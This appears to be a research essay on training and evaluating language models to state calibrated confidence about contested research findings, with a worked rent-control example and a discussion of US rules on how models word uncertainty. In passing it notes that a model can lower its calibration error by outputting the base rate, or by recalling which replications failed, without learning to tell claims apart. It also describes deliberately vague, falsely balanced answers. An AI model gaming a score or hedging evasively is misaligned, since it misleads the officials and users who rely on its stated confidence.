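Most of these papers report calibration error first, but this error can fall without the model learning anything about its own uncertainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that it can fall just because accuracy rises. For example, a model that always gives 100% confidence has an error of 0.40 when 60% of its answers are right and 0.20 when 80% are right. The error can also reach zero if the model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

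*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence. Their calibration errors were almost equal, between 0.036 and 0.043, but a measure based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the three measures covered somewhat different questions, but calibration error alone would have given no reason to prefer one of them.

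The risk is greater with research findings. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every finding, switching to the base rate of 50% would improve its Brier score by 0.16. Matching the teams' best models from the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge at distinguishing claims that replicate from those that don't would improve it by about 0.02. A calibration reward would therefore favor learning the base rate eight times as strongly as learning to tell claims apart. Training could easily produce a model that assigns about 50% to every finding and still has a very low calibration error.

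### Stuck on a few numbers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before any calibration training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

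Suppose the true chance is 30%, and a model's answer is 90% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other. How strongly training pushes the model towards 30% depends on how often it gives that answer and how much better that answer scores than the average attempt. The push is about 25 times weaker than if the model gave each answer half the time.

Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model kept using a few high confidence scores and shifted between them until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. AUC didn't improve during the training run they tracked. In their final tests, however, AUC on maths was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training, so RLCR did improve how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

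To fix this, they add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 answers, the targets still average 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target, so it learns to use the whole confidence scale.

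Starting RLCR from this point cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUC on the other subjects rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. As with Lee and Lee's reward, training mostly improved calibration on new subjects and did little for resolution.

### From trivia to research findings

None of these studies tested its models on whether research findings hold up. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tests, which also involve uncertain outcomes, but those tests used general-purpose models rather than models trained by the methods above.

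*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on real events. All the events were settled after the models' training data ended. The instructions asked the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant. Even so, when the models were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

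Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every event the overall 40% rate. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, but the worst score, GPT-5.2's, is partly an artefact. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It went below 50% only once and was still right 65% of the time, which would be impossible if every higher number had meant "yes", since only 40% of the events happened. This confusion doesn't affect the error rates at high confidence, but they are still weak evidence about policy research, because 83 of the questions were about sports and only four about economics.

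Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. Official life tables give the true chance, so the test measures how well a model judges uncertainty that more factual knowledge would not remove. When a guess had to be within a year, models claimed a 34% chance of success, but the true chance was about 10%. Models built for step-by-step reasoning adjusted to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models, with a calibration error of 0.04 on the whole test compared with 0.15 for chat models. A model trained for calibration on easy questions could still be overconfident on harder ones.

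Training may also work less well for research findings. In trivia and maths, a model is usually unsure because it half remembers a fact or its attempts at a problem disagree, and training can teach it to lower its confidence when it detects those signs. A doubtful published finding may show neither sign. For example, a model may remember perfectly that a trial of 91 pupils found a benefit from growth mindset lessons, and repeat it the same way every time. If the model has learned to trust clear memories, it would then be confident because its memory is clear, even though the finding is doubtful. The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs are closer to policy research because the evidence is incomplete, but a missing paragraph is much easier to spot than a biased comparison group.

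Vivalt's results are a reason for some optimism, since recent models gave roughly calibrated ranges for the effects of economic experiments they could not have seen. But the study doesn't show what training produced this calibration, so we can't attribute it to calibration rewards.

The direct approach would be to train on research claims with known outcomes. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, whereas SCORE's main replication study has 274 claims, probably too few to teach a model which features of a study matter. Registered studies whose results are pending could supply many more, and they have the advantage of reporting effect sizes. Developers would also have to decide what counts as correct when researchers disagree, because a calibration reward will make a model confident in whatever answers are labeled correct in training.

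## Choosing the answer key for contested findings

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching its answer key, even if the key is wrong about the world. Suppose a developer turns published papers into training questions and marks "yes" as correct whenever the paper reported a significant effect. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of published claims are significant, but only about half of the positive claims they tested replicated. A model that can't tell one claim from another would get these Brier scores:

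| Stated confidence | Key: published results (90% hold) | Key: replications (50% hold) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on published results would therefore push the model towards 90% confidence. The developer might never notice, because the model would be right about 90% of new published results and would look perfectly calibrated. EconCausal's labels come from published papers, so they are riskier for training than for testing.

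Developers have at least five alternatives. The table's last column refers to the three claims about tutoring: that the result would recur, that the average effect is real, and that the policy would work in the user's district.

| Answer key | How much exists | Main bias | Who could game it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication outcomes | 274 claims from SCORE, several hundred from other projects | Few costly studies, no null results | Whoever picks the studies and sample sizes | Whether a result would recur |
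| Experiments not yet published | About 1,500 usable questions in 2026 | Well-described trials that someone wrote up | Researchers who see results early | Whether an average effect is real |
| Corrected meta-analyses | Any topic with enough studies | The assumed amount of publication bias | Whoever picks the studies and the correction | The average effect and, roughly, the range across places |
| Expert opinion | Almost any question | Optimism and shared beliefs | Whoever picks the panel and the wording | Whether experts disagree |
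| Many analyses of one dataset | Any study with available data | Mistakes the analysts share | Whoever instructs the analysts | Whether a result depends on the analysis |

None of the five directly settles what a policy would do in the user's district. Trials with many sites come closest, because a developer could train a model on some sites and score its forecasts for the others.

### Too few replications

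A developer who checks calibration by sorting the 274 SCORE claims into ten equal bands by stated confidence will have about 27 claims in each band. If 70% of a band replicated, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/27), or about 9 percentage points. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 87%, so the developer couldn't tell a calibrated model from a fairly overconfident one.

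Even that is optimistic, because the claims come from only 164 papers and claims from the same paper may succeed or fail together. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 625 claims in each band, or 6,250 in total, about 23 times as many as SCORE tested. Using three bands instead of ten would give a standard error of about 0.05 but hide errors within each band.

The claims are also an unrepresentative sample for training, because they come from older papers that were cheap enough to test again. Newer models may have been trained on the results too, and could get a calibration reward by recalling which claims failed instead of learning to judge new ones. Future projects could keep some outcomes private for testing, but this would leave even fewer for training.

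A replication's outcome also depends on its sample size, which its budget limits. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 200 people will reach significance about 29% of the time, one with 545 people 65% of the time, and one with 2,000 people 99% of the time. The same true claim could therefore be marked right or wrong depending on the replication's budget. Someone could also make a field look bad by running small replications, or good by choosing its safest findings to replicate.

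A successful replication can also mislead. Vu and Faridani estimate that, for social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*, a result with a P value of 0.05 has a 76% chance of reflecting a true effect close to zero. After one successful replication of the same size, the chance is still 21%, so it would be overconfident to record the claim as simply true in the answer key.

### Results that nobody has seen

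In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an archive of 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as if it were a representative sample of Americans, and predicted each effect by comparing its answers with and without the treatment. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that GPT-4 could not have memorised because they were not public when its training data ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had put the correlation at 0.85 in an earlier version of the work, *AI Forecasting*.

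The predictions were also systematically too large, which a correlation can't show. A model that doubled every effect would have the same correlation as one that got every size right. Anyone using an answer key made from new experiments therefore has to score the size of each effect, as Vivalt did.

Vivalt's study shows how little clean data there is. A search for results first released in 2026 found 100 candidate records, which yielded 39 usable papers. AI models wrote 14,103 forecasting questions from the registered plans, but only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and only 1,459, from 36 papers, passed every check. Damani and colleagues used about fourteen times as many questions to train one small model. Questions from the same paper also overlap, so the 1,459 contain much less information than 1,459 separate trials would.

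As models are updated, fewer papers are recent enough to test them. All 36 papers came out late enough to test GPT-5.5, but only 21 could be used for GPT-6 Astra. Results can also leak before a paper is published. Vivalt excluded studies whose findings had already appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or the press, and the models did recall some results from the excluded papers.

Older experiments are easier to find but less reliable as tests. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate participants in foreign-policy experiments. The simulations matched the direction of the human effects in all three individual experiments and in five of six group comparisons, though the effect sizes were off. But the original results came out in 2022, about two years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so they may have been in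 its training data.

New trials are probably the best answer key for whether an average effect is real, because most of them are randomised, but they aren't a fair sample of policy questions. For example, Vivalt's papers all had detailed plans and reported results. If researchers abandon trials with disappointing results, publication bias returns to the answer key. A developer could reduce this by recording forecasts for every registered trial in advance and following up with researchers who never report their results. This is only a proposal, and producing a large training set this way would take years.

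### Soft targets from meta-analyses

Most training examples have one correct answer, but a contested finding can instead have a soft target, which is a set of probabilities that the model learns to match. For example, the target might be a 20% chance that a programme does harm, a 50% chance of a small gain and a 30% chance of a large one. A meta-analysis can supply these probabilities for topics where no new trial is due.

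The probabilities will be wrong if the meta-analysis is biased. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which the average effect in meta-analyses was nearly three times that in large replications. Three standard corrections for publication bias did not meaningfully close the gap. This may be partly because each correction estimates the bias from the same small set of published studies it is meant to correct.

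Li and colleagues instead assume a figure for how much likelier a significant positive result is to be published, then give the other results that much more weight. Take 30 equally precise studies with significant gains averaging 0.40 SD, and ten others averaging 0.05 SD:

| How much likelier significant gains are to be published | Corrected average (SD) |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 0.31 |
| 5 times | 0.18 |
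| 10 times | 0.13 |

The correction therefore depends heavily on a number that the analyst chooses. Other meta-analyses can guide the choice, but for developmental psychology, where the bias seems worst, Li and colleagues could find only an estimate based on five meta-analyses.

They use the corrected results to forecast a range for each site's result in a future replication, allowing for real differences between sites and for each site's sampling error. In simulations with strong publication bias, the uncorrected forecasts were too high more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 55% for the corrected ones. However, the correction used the true amount of bias, which nobody knows in practice.

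The method did less well on real data. An earlier meta-analysis found that about two-thirds of infants preferred characters who helped others, but when 37 laboratories repeated the test, 49% of infants did. Every forecasting method's 95% ranges contained fewer than 95% of the laboratories' results. A model trained on these ranges would have learned to be overconfident.

Soft targets could still be useful when real outcomes are scarce. Collecting more outcomes reduces their noise but doesn't correct a biased soft target. With 27 outcomes in a band, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a soft target that is 10 points off is roughly as good. With 270 outcomes, the standard error falls to 3 points and the outcomes are clearly better than that soft target. For most policy topics, developers have much closer to 27 outcomes than 270.

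Some evidence suggests that soft targets improve calibration. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, turned a language model's scores and stated confidence into soft targets and trained a smaller model on them. Calibration error fell by 43% and the Brier score by 34%. But the task was to rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and people had already rated those texts. Soft targets have not been tested on judging research findings.

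### Experts and repeated analyses

Expert opinion is available for almost any claim, and pooled forecasts can be good. Woike and co-authors found that the average forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the effects in one large behavioural experiment, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts. If models already match the experts, training on expert forecasts adds little. It could also make a model worse by passing on the optimism seen in prediction markets for replications. Expert opinion is a better answer key for whether specialists disagree about a claim, and a model needs that information before it calls the claim settled.

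AI agents have made it cheaper to reanalyse a study's data many times. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and a claim from each of 180 SCORE studies and ran it five times on each. It reached the published conclusion in 80% of the studies that gave a usable estimate, and its average estimate was within 0.05 SD of the published effect in 24%.

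For 82 of the studies, they could compare the model with human analysts:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the published conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Within 0.05 SD of the published effect | 40% | 28% |

The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that this may reflect a tendency to stay close to the paper rather than greater accuracy. If so, an answer key made from AI reanalyses would bring back much of the bias in published results. The people and the model also had different instructions, so the comparison can't show which was closer to the truth.

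Reviewing the analyses may not help much. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about stock trading on the same data, and written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. Listing every reasonable analysis in advance is also difficult. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the researchers' list of categories, and one choice missing from the list changed a conclusion.

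The spread of a model's answers to a repeated question can understate its uncertainty, so it is a poor substitute for data. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that simulated respondents vary too little, which makes any conclusion from repeated answers look more precise than it is. The gap can be large. When Vivalt repeated each request, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 SD on average, but they missed the reported effects by 0.098 SD.

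The spread of genuine reanalyses is still useful for widening a model's range, as in the DACA example. A developer could make that spread harder to manipulate by using equal numbers of agents with opposing instructions, much as Miao and colleagues did.

### Scoring a range against an uncertain result

Suppose a model forecasts that a tutoring scheme will add 0.10 SD to test scores, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for its uncertainty about the true effect. A later trial estimates a gain of 0.22 SD, with a standard error of 0.06. The trial has its own random error, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would usually miss the trial's estimate. The developer should allow for both kinds of uncertainty:

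expected spread of the trial's estimate = √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10

The estimate is 0.12 above the forecast, or 1.2 times the expected spread, which is an ordinary miss. To turn this into a reward, the developer can draw a bell curve centred on 0.10 with this spread, and take the natural logarithm of its height at 0.22. Higher scores are better, and this is a proper scoring rule. Here are three models that all forecast 0.10 SD but differ in how sure they are:

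| Model's uncertainty (SD) | Score, allowing for the trial's error | Score, ignoring the trial's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −15.0 |
| 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The model with moderate uncertainty scores best either way. But if the developer treats the trial's estimate as exact, the most confident model gets a very poor score for a miss that could be mostly due to error in the trial itself. Over many trials, this would train models to give ranges that are too wide for a user who wants to know the true effect.

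Vivalt uses a simpler adjustment, subtracting the squared standard error from the squared miss. Here that gives 0.0108 (0.12² − 0.06²) instead of 0.0144. For the questions where Vivalt could make this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so nearly two-fifths of its apparent error came from sampling error in the trials. This works well for comparing models, but it scores only the central forecast, so a model gets no credit for giving a sensible range.

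Neither adjustment corrects a biased trial. Under the logarithmic score, one misrecorded result can also outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. A developer could instead average the Brier score over many thresholds, such as a gain above 0.05 SD or above 0.10 SD, which limits how much any one mistake can affect the score.

### What a yes-or-no key leaves out

Suppose the key records only whether the scheme raised scores. The model that forecast a gain of 0.10 SD with an uncertainty of 0.08 gives an 89% chance of some gain, and so does another model that forecasts 0.30 SD with an uncertainty of 0.24. The two models would receive the same grade whatever the outcome. But if the scheme is worth its cost only when it adds at least 0.10 SD, the first forecast implies a 50% chance that it is worth the cost and the second implies an 80% chance.

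A key based on statistical significance is even worse. If the scheme really adds 0.10 SD, a trial with a standard error of 0.06 has only about a 38% chance of finding a significant gain, so the key would usually mark a worthwhile scheme as a failure.

The whole range of a forecast also matters when a government is choosing what to try next. Vivalt picked the top tenth of forecasts by their average and then by their optimistic end, the level that the model gave the result a 10% chance of exceeding. Switching to the optimistic end changed 21% to 40% of the choices, depending on the model. Some optimistic ends were high only because the trials were imprecise, but a department that wants to pilot risky ideas with a large possible gain needs to know them, and a yes-or-no forecast leaves them out.

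### Claims that may never resolve

An obvious objection is that the most contested claims have no outcome to train on. For example, no experiment will randomly assign executions to American states. Where more research is possible, it can make a forecast more precise but can't remove real variation between places, as *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) points out.

Supporters of calibration training can reply that a model may learn general habits from claims that do resolve, such as distrusting small samples, and apply them to claims that don't. There is some evidence that training carries over to new studies, though it comes from teaching models to predict how people respond rather than to judge how confident to be. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments,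 and their strongest model's predictions improved by 36% in completely unseen studies.

The evidence on confidence itself is weaker. In the tests of calibration rewards, some skill carried over to unfamiliar questions, and in the Predicting Replicability Challenge, some carried over to a new project. But much of it was lost, and all of those questions had answers.

Training on randomised trials teaches a model that a large sample and a small standard error justify confidence. That lesson may not apply to claims that never resolve. In the research on executions, thousands of county records gave precise-looking answers that depended on untestable assumptions, so a model that judges trials well could still be badly overconfident about those answers.

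One possible remedy is to train the model on invented datasets where the developer knows the true effect but the data can't reveal it. The model would earn the best score by giving a wide range, however many records it had. A developer could also run a partial test with real studies by training a model on randomised trials, then asking it about policies that researchers first studied by comparing places and later tested in a trial. If the model gave suitably wide ranges when given only the early comparisons, that would be better evidence that its caution carries over than success on more trials. Both ideas are proposals, and the test would need trials whose results were not in the model's training data.

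## Rules on how models should word uncertainty

A well-calibrated model can still mislead an official if its wording conveys more or less doubt than it should. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describe how each company wants its models to behave and include rules about this. For models that the American government buys, the White House set out two principles in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025. Vought (2025), the director of the budget office, then told agencies how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

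| Rules | What they apply to | What they require | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | OpenAI's models, by default | Mention doubt when it should affect what the user does | OpenAI |
| Claude's Constitution | Anthropic's general-access models | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has | Anthropic |
| Executive order and guidance | Language models that federal agencies buy | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Agencies, largely from vendors' documents |

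### What the rules require

OpenAI wants a model to express more doubt when it is less sure and when a mistake would harm the user more. By default, the model should use phrases like "I think" or "it might be", and quantify its confidence with percentages or confidence intervals only on request. It can still give a rough range for an uncertain quantity. For example, it could say that a policy would probably remove 5% to 20% of rental homes, but it shouldn't add that it is 80% sure unless someone asks.

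OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because scores that fit it can favor either choice. Suppose a model is 60% sure, and a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5. If a confident wrong answer scores −0.6, answering confidently averages 0.36 and hedging averages 0.28. If a confident wrong answer scores −2, answering confidently averages −0.2, so hedging is better.

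On disputed topics, OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, and to avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. But its approved sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy lists benefits and drawbacks without giving the likely size of any effect. That is reasonable for the part of the question that depends on values, but a model that learned to treat factual questions the same way would be of little use to an official.

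OpenAI has revised the document twice since that version. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in August 2026 to how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. They mention no change to the default against using percentages.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to hold calibrated beliefs, even where these conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body, and to express them with the confidence it actually has. Both matter, because a model could accurately report confidence that is far too high. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat them as a breach of honesty. But they also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect society as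 a whole.

The executive order applies only to AI models the government buys. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty. Its neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

### Who checks, and how

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses, including its own, which may have raised its score, although people had checked the grading instructions against sample answers. The test has fewer than three prompts per part on average, which might be enough to catch a model that never hedges but is too few to measure calibration.

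Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow its constitution and promises to report when it does not. It has also published a test of political even-handedness, which gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides and has another model judge whether it handled both equally well. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The scores depend partly on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Llama 4's result was noticeably different when GPT-5 graded a check on 250 prompts, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral-sounding reply that had not done what the user asked.

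A high score shows that a model treats the two sides alike, but the model's answers may still be inaccurate. A model could be equally vague about a well-supported claim and a baseless one and still look even-handed.

Vought requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its test results, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask how the model is instructed to handle contradictory information and how it performed on bias tests with paired prompts. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Hickok (2026) objects that these rules let vendors evaluate themselves.

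The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter contract clause in March 2026. That draft would have let officials test a model for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing their methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The agency revised the clause in June after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but requires the government to explain an alleged breach and give the contractor a chance to fix it before ending the contract over it. The public had until August to comment.

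### One question about rent control

Suppose a city is considering a cap on rent increases in existing buildings, and a resident asks a model whether the cap would make housing more affordable.

The best-known evidence on rent control comes from San Francisco, where voters extended it to small older buildings in 1994. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found in 2019 that tenants in the newly controlled buildings became more likely to stay, while landlords cut the supply of rental housing in those buildings by 15%, partly by selling to owner-occupiers. They calculated that the lost housing raised rents across the city by about 5%. Konstantin Kholodilin's 2024 review of more than 100 studies found that rent control usually holds down rents in controlled homes but has a range of harmful side effects.

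Here are three answers a model could give:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Justified confidence | A cap would probably keep rents lower for tenants who stay in the covered flats, but make it harder and more expensive for others to find a home. I'd expect the covered buildings to lose roughly 5% to 20% of their rental homes over a decade or so. The evidence for the direction is fairly good, but the size is uncertain because it comes from only a few cities. I'd expect a smaller loss if landlords could raise rents with inflation, or if the city restricted sales to owner-occupiers. |
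| False balance | Rent control is a complex and controversial issue. Supporters say it protects tenants, while critics say it reduces the supply of housing. Experts disagree, and the effects depend on local circumstances. |
| Overconfidence | Rent control doesn't work. Economists agree that it makes housing less affordable, and it would raise rents in your city by 5%. |

The range in the first answer is a judgement based on these studies. The answer follows OpenAI's default because it gives a range for the loss of homes without stating confidence as a percentage. It also lets the resident decide whether protecting current tenants justifies the harm to future ones.

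The falsely balanced answer breaks OpenAI's rule on giving views attention in proportion to the evidence. In 2012, 81% of the University of Chicago's panel of economists disagreed that rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing in cities such as New York and San Francisco, and only 2% agreed. The answer would also break Anthropic's rule against deliberate vagueness if the model had a clearer view and withheld it. It might satisfy the executive order's duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but it does badly on the duty to prioritise scientific inquiry.

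The overconfident answer breaks all three sets of rules on uncertainty, though the executive order applies only if a federal agency bought the model. It presents a calculation for San Francisco as a forecast for another city. It also leaves out the benefit to current tenants, so when it says "doesn't work", it states a judgement about whose interests matter most as if it were a finding.

### How readers take hedges

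OpenAI prefers words to percentages, but readers disagree about what the words mean. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported that people sampled in 24 countries read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. A model could also add a number, as in "likely (about 70%)".

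Hedges can reduce overreliance on AI. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. The effects of impersonal phrases like "it's not clear, but" were weaker and not statistically significant. "The evidence is mixed" is also impersonal, so it may do less than intended to make readers check an answer.

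Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted models too much. They then rewrote the models' explanations so that the wording matched the models' internal confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

The risk is that hedges also put people off sound answers. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right, and readers accept 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones:

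| What the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 27 |
| Everything | 42 | 18 |
| 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 right ones | 59 | 20 |

Hedging every answer avoids nine wrong ones but loses 21 right ones. Hedging selectively avoids seven wrong ones and loses only four right ones, but it requires a model that can distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

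Stating uncertainty in numbers may reduce trust less than stating it in words. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments in 2020 with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty about a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was in words. The experiments used news and official statistics, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's forecast about a policy.

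Training can also discourage hedging. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that these raters tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. A developer could therefore write a sound rule about expressing uncertainty and still train its models to break it.

### False balance and false certainty

People who worry about false balance can point to vendors' incentives. A vendor may lose a government contract if officials judge an answer ideological, but is unlikely to lose one over a noncommittal answer. The terms are also vague. Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice, and a nervous vendor could decide that any finding one party dislikes is risky. The first draft of the federal contract clause would have made this worse, because a vendor that doesn't know how officials will test its model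 has more reason to be cautious.

Others worry more that models present one side's reading of the research as settled. This is a serious concern too. Tests of models' answers to economic questions have found political leanings in both directions, and published studies are a biased sample of results. Agreement among experts isn't proof, because they may share assumptions. A model that repeats the same reading to millions of people could make an error much harder to notice.

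The same model can be too vague about hot spots policing and too sure about executions. A rule requiring more balance or more confidence on every political question will therefore improve some answers and make others worse.

### Telling justified doubt from political caution

Testers can check a model for political bias by reversing the political direction of a claim while keeping the evidence fixed. For example, they could describe a study that found a rent cap reduced homelessness by 8%, then change only "reduced" to "increased" and compare the model's confidence in the two findings. A difference wouldn't prove bias, because earlier research may make one result more plausible than the other.

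A cleaner version would use an invented programme that no one has studied and change only which party supports it. If the details of the study stay the same and party support tells the model nothing else about the programme, its confidence should stay the same too. Possible results include:

| No party named | Left-wing support | Right-wing support | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Confidence follows the evidence |
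| 75% | 55% | 55% | Caution about politics |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | A lean to the left |

A test that compared only the two parties would not detect the caution in the second row. The tester should also ask readers how sure each answer sounds, since the percentage could be the same in every answer while the wording is vaguer for political claims.

The reverse test keeps the politics fixed and changes the evidence. A tester might show a model the claim that a rent cap reduced the housing supply, supported first by one small comparison of cities and then by several large studies with sound comparison groups. The model should be more confident the second time. If it calls the evidence mixed both times, its doubt comes from something other than the evidence.

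Neither test shows whether the original level of confidence was right. Checking that requires political and non-political claims with known outcomes. If the political claims that a model rates at 55% hold up 75% of the time, and its other forecasts are calibrated, the model is probably too cautious about politics. Thirty independent political claims would probably be enough to reveal a gap of 20 points, but not a gap of five.
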